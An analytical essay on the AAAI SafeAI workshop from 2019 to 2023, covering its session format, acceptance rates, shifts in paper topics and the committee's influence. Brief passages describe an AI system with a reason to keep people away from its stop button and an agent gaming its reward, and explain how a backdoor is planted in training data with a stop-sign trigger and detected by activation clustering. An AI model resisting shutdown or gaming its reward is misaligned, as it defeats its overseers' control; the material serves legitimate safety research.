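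Espinoza and colleagues told participants in their opening slides for 2020 that the AI safety community "must be voraciously interdisciplinary if it is to be useful". They also warned that, with so many perspectives in the room, someone could probably criticize any of the day's papers harshly, because every author had likely missed something important, and they asked for constructive discussion instead. In *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) repeated the warning but left out the line about being interdisciplinary, though one missing line is weak evidence that the aims had changed.

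### Ten minutes, then a critic

The organizers built the sessions around argument. Each full paper had a ten-minute talk. A discussant then gave a critical review of all the papers in the session and joined the authors and the audience in a debate. In 2020 the session on assurance cases had 40 minutes for two papers, so about half was free for discussion if the speakers kept to time. Poster presenters had two minutes each and discussed their work further over coffee and lunch.

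Some discussants came from a different field than the authors. According to the 2020 program page, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute discussed the assurance cases. Alec Banks, who wrote about requirements for machine learning, discussed a paper by John Burden and José Hernández-Orallo on how general and how controllable an AI system is. In 2022, Burden and the safety engineer Gabriel Pedroza discussed the session on safe reinforcement learning. The organizers' summaries do not include what anyone said in these debates, so it is hard to know whether the format changed any minds.

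### Submissions and acceptances

| Edition | Submissions | Full papers | Talks | Posters | Full-paper rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 33 | 12 | – | 10 | 36% | 67% |
| 2020 | 45 | 13 | 2 | 15 | 29% | 67% |
| 2021 | 44 | 13 | 1 | 11 | 30% | 57% |
| 2022 | 53 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 34% | 62% |
| 2023 | 48 | 17 | – | 11 | 35% | 58% |

The counts come from the organizers' reports and summaries. The 2022 figures are in the report by Aha and colleagues. For 2021, Aakur, Aha and colleagues give the same numbers as the summary in that year's proceedings.

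The table's acceptance rate for 2019 differs from the published one. Barash and colleagues report 12 accepted papers out of 33 and "an overall acceptance rate of 39 percent", but 12 of 33 is 36%. Thirteen of 33 would be 39%, so the organizers may have also counted the paper that accompanied Peter Eckersley's invited talk. The program that CSER published supports this a little, because its nine posters, the 12 accepted papers and Eckersley's paper add up to the 22 papers that CSER mentions.

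Every year, the workshop accepted more than half of its submissions in some form. The reviewers' main power was therefore to decide whether a paper got ten minutes of presentation time or two, and the range of subjects depended heavily on what people submitted.

### What the papers were about

In the next table each paper counts once, under the subject of its title, or of its session if the title is unclear. The rows are:

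- **Assurance and driving:** evidence that a whole system is safe, and work on vehicles and robots.
- **Robustness and attacks:** the reliability and security of the trained model, including how well it estimates its own uncertainty.
- **Alignment and advanced AI:** the goals and rewards of AI agents, side effects, shutdown and AGI.
- **Ethics and policy:** fairness, explanations, law and standards.

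| Subject | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance and driving | 6 (27%) | 9 (38%) | 10 (36%) |
| Robustness and attacks | 5 (23%) | 9 (38%) | 16 (57%) |
| Alignment and advanced AI | 7 (32%) | 4 (17%) | 2 (7%) |
| Ethics and policy | 3 (14%) | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| Other | 1 (5%) | 0 | 0 |
| *All papers* | *22* | *24* | *28* |

The 2019 column includes Eckersley's paper. The 2021 column leaves out the one accepted talk, because the organizers' summary does not give its title.

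Alignment went from the largest group to a very small one, while robustness more than doubled its share. Another reader would classify some of the papers differently. Two of the seven alignment papers from 2019, a broad survey of AI characteristics and a poster on addictive behavior in AI agents, are doubtful. Two robustness papers from 2023, on safe reinforcement learning and on agents trained to defeat other agents, could count as alignment. If all four were moved, alignment's share would still fall from 23% to 14%.

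The fall was less steady than it looks from three columns. The 2020 edition had a full session on fairness and a poster on AI debate, a proposed way to supervise advanced systems by having two of them argue before a human judge. In 2022 there was a session on bias, fairness and value alignment, and Ben Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen presented a poster on near-term AI as an existential risk factor. Ethics was therefore still on the program the year before it disappeared from the papers in 2023.

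### A paper from each tradition

Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik's 2019 paper, "How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?", is about a basic problem in safety engineering. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driverless car is supposed to work, such as certain streets, in daylight, without snow. Engineers also need to list the objects the car may meet and the events it must handle. Barash and colleagues write in their summary of the session that engineers must consider all three to ensure safety.

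The number of combinations grows quickly as such lists get longer. If an engineer describes the surroundings with just ten conditions (light, rain, road surface and so on) and each can take three values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, not counting anything pedestrians might do. Nobody can test them all on real streets, so the engineer has to choose some and justify the choice. Any condition missing from the list is one of the "unknown unknowns" that worried participants at the 2020 Landscape meeting.

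A machine learning paper on backdoors, by Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM Research, won the 2019 best paper award. To plant a backdoor, an attacker slips altered examples into the training data, such as pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square on them, labelled as speed limit signs. The trained network classifies ordinary stop signs correctly and passes the usual tests. It misclassifies only stop signs with the yellow square, which the attacker can later stick on a real sign.

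Chen and colleagues looked for backdoors with "activation clustering". Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally. The defender runs the training images through the network, records the activations, and groups images with the same label by how similar their activations are. Real speed limit signs and doctored stop signs get the same label, but the network processes them differently, so the images tend to fall into two groups. The defender can then inspect the suspicious one.

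In 2021, Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak wrote about a more distant danger, from "bounded-rational" agents, which make mistakes, that can also modify themselves. A perfectly rational agent has a reason to leave its goal alone, because a version of itself with a different goal would be worse at achieving the present one. An agent that makes mistakes can misjudge a change and accept it. It will then judge the next change by its altered standards, so the errors may build up. If each modification reduced an agent's performance on its original goal by 1%, 100 modifications would leave 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of that performance.

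Someone certifying a car could use the IBM method fairly directly, as evidence that nobody has tampered with the part that reads road signs. It is much harder to see how they would use a result about self-modifying agents. This may be one reason robustness papers fitted in easily at a workshop full of engineers.

### An attempt to join the traditions

Two of the organizers, Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, tried to connect near-term and long-term safety themselves. They wrote "Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics" for the 2019 edition with Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Shahar Avin. Barash and colleagues describe the paper as covering characteristics that matter in both near-term and long-term safety problems. It was one of five candidates for the best paper award.

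Starting from characteristics lets researchers ask the same question about very different systems, such as whether an operator can interrupt a warehouse robot or a hypothetical AGI. The two groups can then compare their answers, even if they disagree about when or whether AGI will arrive. The weakness is that a solution for one system may not work for another. A stop button may be enough for the robot but useless against a system that has a reason to keep people away from it.

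Hernández-Orallo continued this line of work in 2020, in the paper with Burden that Banks discussed. From the first edition on, one of the eight questions in the organizers' call for papers was also how measures of capability and generality affect safety, which is very close to Hernández-Orallo's own research. Judging by the titles of the accepted papers, few authors outside this small group took up the question.

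### Speakers, panels and prizes

The organizers could choose their invited speakers freely, while the papers depended on what researchers submitted. In 2019, Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, spoke about the agency's program for assuring autonomous systems. Francesca Rossi of IBM spoke about ethical limits on AI, and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain spoke about adversarial robustness. The following year, Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research gave the keynote on the blind spots of AI systems.

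From 2021, most of the companies made vehicles and equipment. Aakur and colleagues record that speakers from Airbus and Thales gave a keynote that year on a joint effort to write standards for AI in aviation. Juliette Mattioli of Thales and Rodolphe Gelin of Renault also gave a talk about tools for trusted AI. In 2023 Martin Rothfelder of Siemens presented safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless regional trains.

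Confiance.ai, a French program that brings companies and research institutes together to develop engineering tools for trustworthy AI, had a special session in 2022 and a panel in 2023. The 2022 session lasted 90 minutes, longer than any session of submitted papers, according to SafeAI. EnnCore, a British research project on safe and transparent neural networks, also had 90 minutes. According to dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022*, Xiaowei Huang, one of the organizers, co-wrote the EnnCore paper, and François Terrier, a former reviewer from CEA LIST, co-wrote the Confiance.ai paper.

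A 2023 panel on AGI and AI alignment does not fit the workshop's apparent drift towards industry. Stuart Russell, Song-Chun Zhu and Mark Nitzberg held the panel, the most direct treatment of advanced AI among the invited sessions of any edition. Zhu worked at two universities in Beijing and at BIGAI, an institute there for research on general AI. Vincent Conitzer also gave a talk that year on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with each other and with people. The invited program thus gave AGI a prominent place in the year when alignment had its smallest share of the papers and the organizers included no existential-risk researcher.

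The prizes went to work on present systems.

| Edition | Subject of the winning paper |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Detecting backdoors in neural networks |
| 2020 | Measuring uncertainty in deep learning; handling uncertain perception in driverless cars |
| 2021 | Predicting crashes of driverless cars in a simulator |
| 2022 | Reinforcement learning that avoids unsafe actions |
| 2023 | Methods for verifying robustness |

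The paper that won the 2022 award comes closest to alignment. It is by Peter He and colleagues and covers "shielding", in which a safeguard blocks an agent's dangerous actions during training.

For the 2020 and 2021 best paper awards, the program committee picked the candidates and the participants voted, as SafeAI explains on its page for the 2020 award. Both of the 2020 winners had a reviewer among their authors, Gereon Weiss and Rick Salay, but two papers are too few to suggest favoritism. In 2023 the workshop chairs voted, according to SafeAI's *Best Paper Award*. The winners' subjects hardly changed when the voters did, which suggests that the participants had much the same taste as the committee.

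### How far the committee shaped the program

In 2020, 2021 and 2023, more than four-fifths of the papers each year came from people who were not on the committee. At least five of the 29 papers and posters on the 2020 program had an organizer or reviewer among their authors. In 2021 it was three of 24, counting Rob Alexander, who is only on the website's list, and in 2023 it was five of 28.

Colleagues of committee members wrote some of the remaining papers. Karsten Roscher, who wrote one of the winning papers of 2020 with Weiss, had papers at every edition from 2020 to 2023, six in total. Counting only committee members misses connections like this one, but it would be a stretch to credit the committee with all six papers, since a researcher in this field had good reasons to submit to SafeAI anyway.

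Alignment papers were much more likely than the others to have a current or future committee member as an author. Both alignment papers accepted in 2023 had a reviewer as a co-author. One, by Russell and colleagues, was about learning a reward from several human teachers, and the other, by Sandhya Saisubramanian and colleagues, was about using explanations to check whether an agent has learned the right reward. In 2019, six of the seven alignment papers had an author who was already an organizer or appeared on the next year's reviewer list, compared with five of the other 15 papers. The seventh alignment paper was Lê Nguyên Hoang's, on "end-to-end alignment".

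This may be because committee members brought alignment work to a workshop that would otherwise have received little of it. Or the organizers may have recruited reviewers from among the authors, which would produce the same pattern in 2019 without any influence from the committee. The 2021 edition counts partly against the first explanation, because three of its four alignment papers, including the one by Tětek and colleagues, had no author on the committee.

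The new reviewers do not explain the growth of robustness very well either. Many of them came from public research bodies and the car industry, so one would expect the committee to favor assurance, which grew much less than robustness between 2019 and 2023.

A workshop held a few months after the first SafeAI shows the limits of a committee's influence more clearly. Victoria Krakovna, who reviewed for SafeAI in 2020, helped organize the Safe ML workshop at the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. Krakovna (2019) writes in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that one of the workshop's main goals was to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together. The organizers arranged the day by type of problem, with near-term and long-term work in each part, and Goodfellow spoke there too.

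Only five of the ICLR workshop's 35 accepted papers, or 14%, dealt with long-term safety or value alignment, while fourteen were about adversarial examples. Krakovna traced the imbalance to the submissions, since half of those on near-term safety were about adversarial examples. Although an alignment researcher had helped run the workshop and had wanted a mixture, the papers still followed the interests of the people who go to ICLR. SafeAI's share in 2019 was higher, at 32%, but different people sorted the papers and the categories were not identical.

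The panelists at Safe ML also discussed how much the two kinds of research have in common. One view was that an AI system that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for the reward function, so work on robustness could help with alignment. Others cautioned that similar problems may need different solutions, and that a fix for today's systems might not be general enough for value alignment. If the first view is right, the growth of robustness research at SafeAI is less of a loss for long-term safety, but little in the accepted titles from 2023 suggests that the work was meant for that use.

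Competition from other AAAI workshops might also have affected which papers SafeAI received. For 2022, Aha and colleagues list separate workshops on adversarial machine learning, assurance of robust AI systems and engineering trustworthy autonomous systems, but none on alignment. Those workshops should have drawn robustness and assurance papers away from SafeAI and left it the alignment ones, but the 2023 program leaned toward robustness and assurance.
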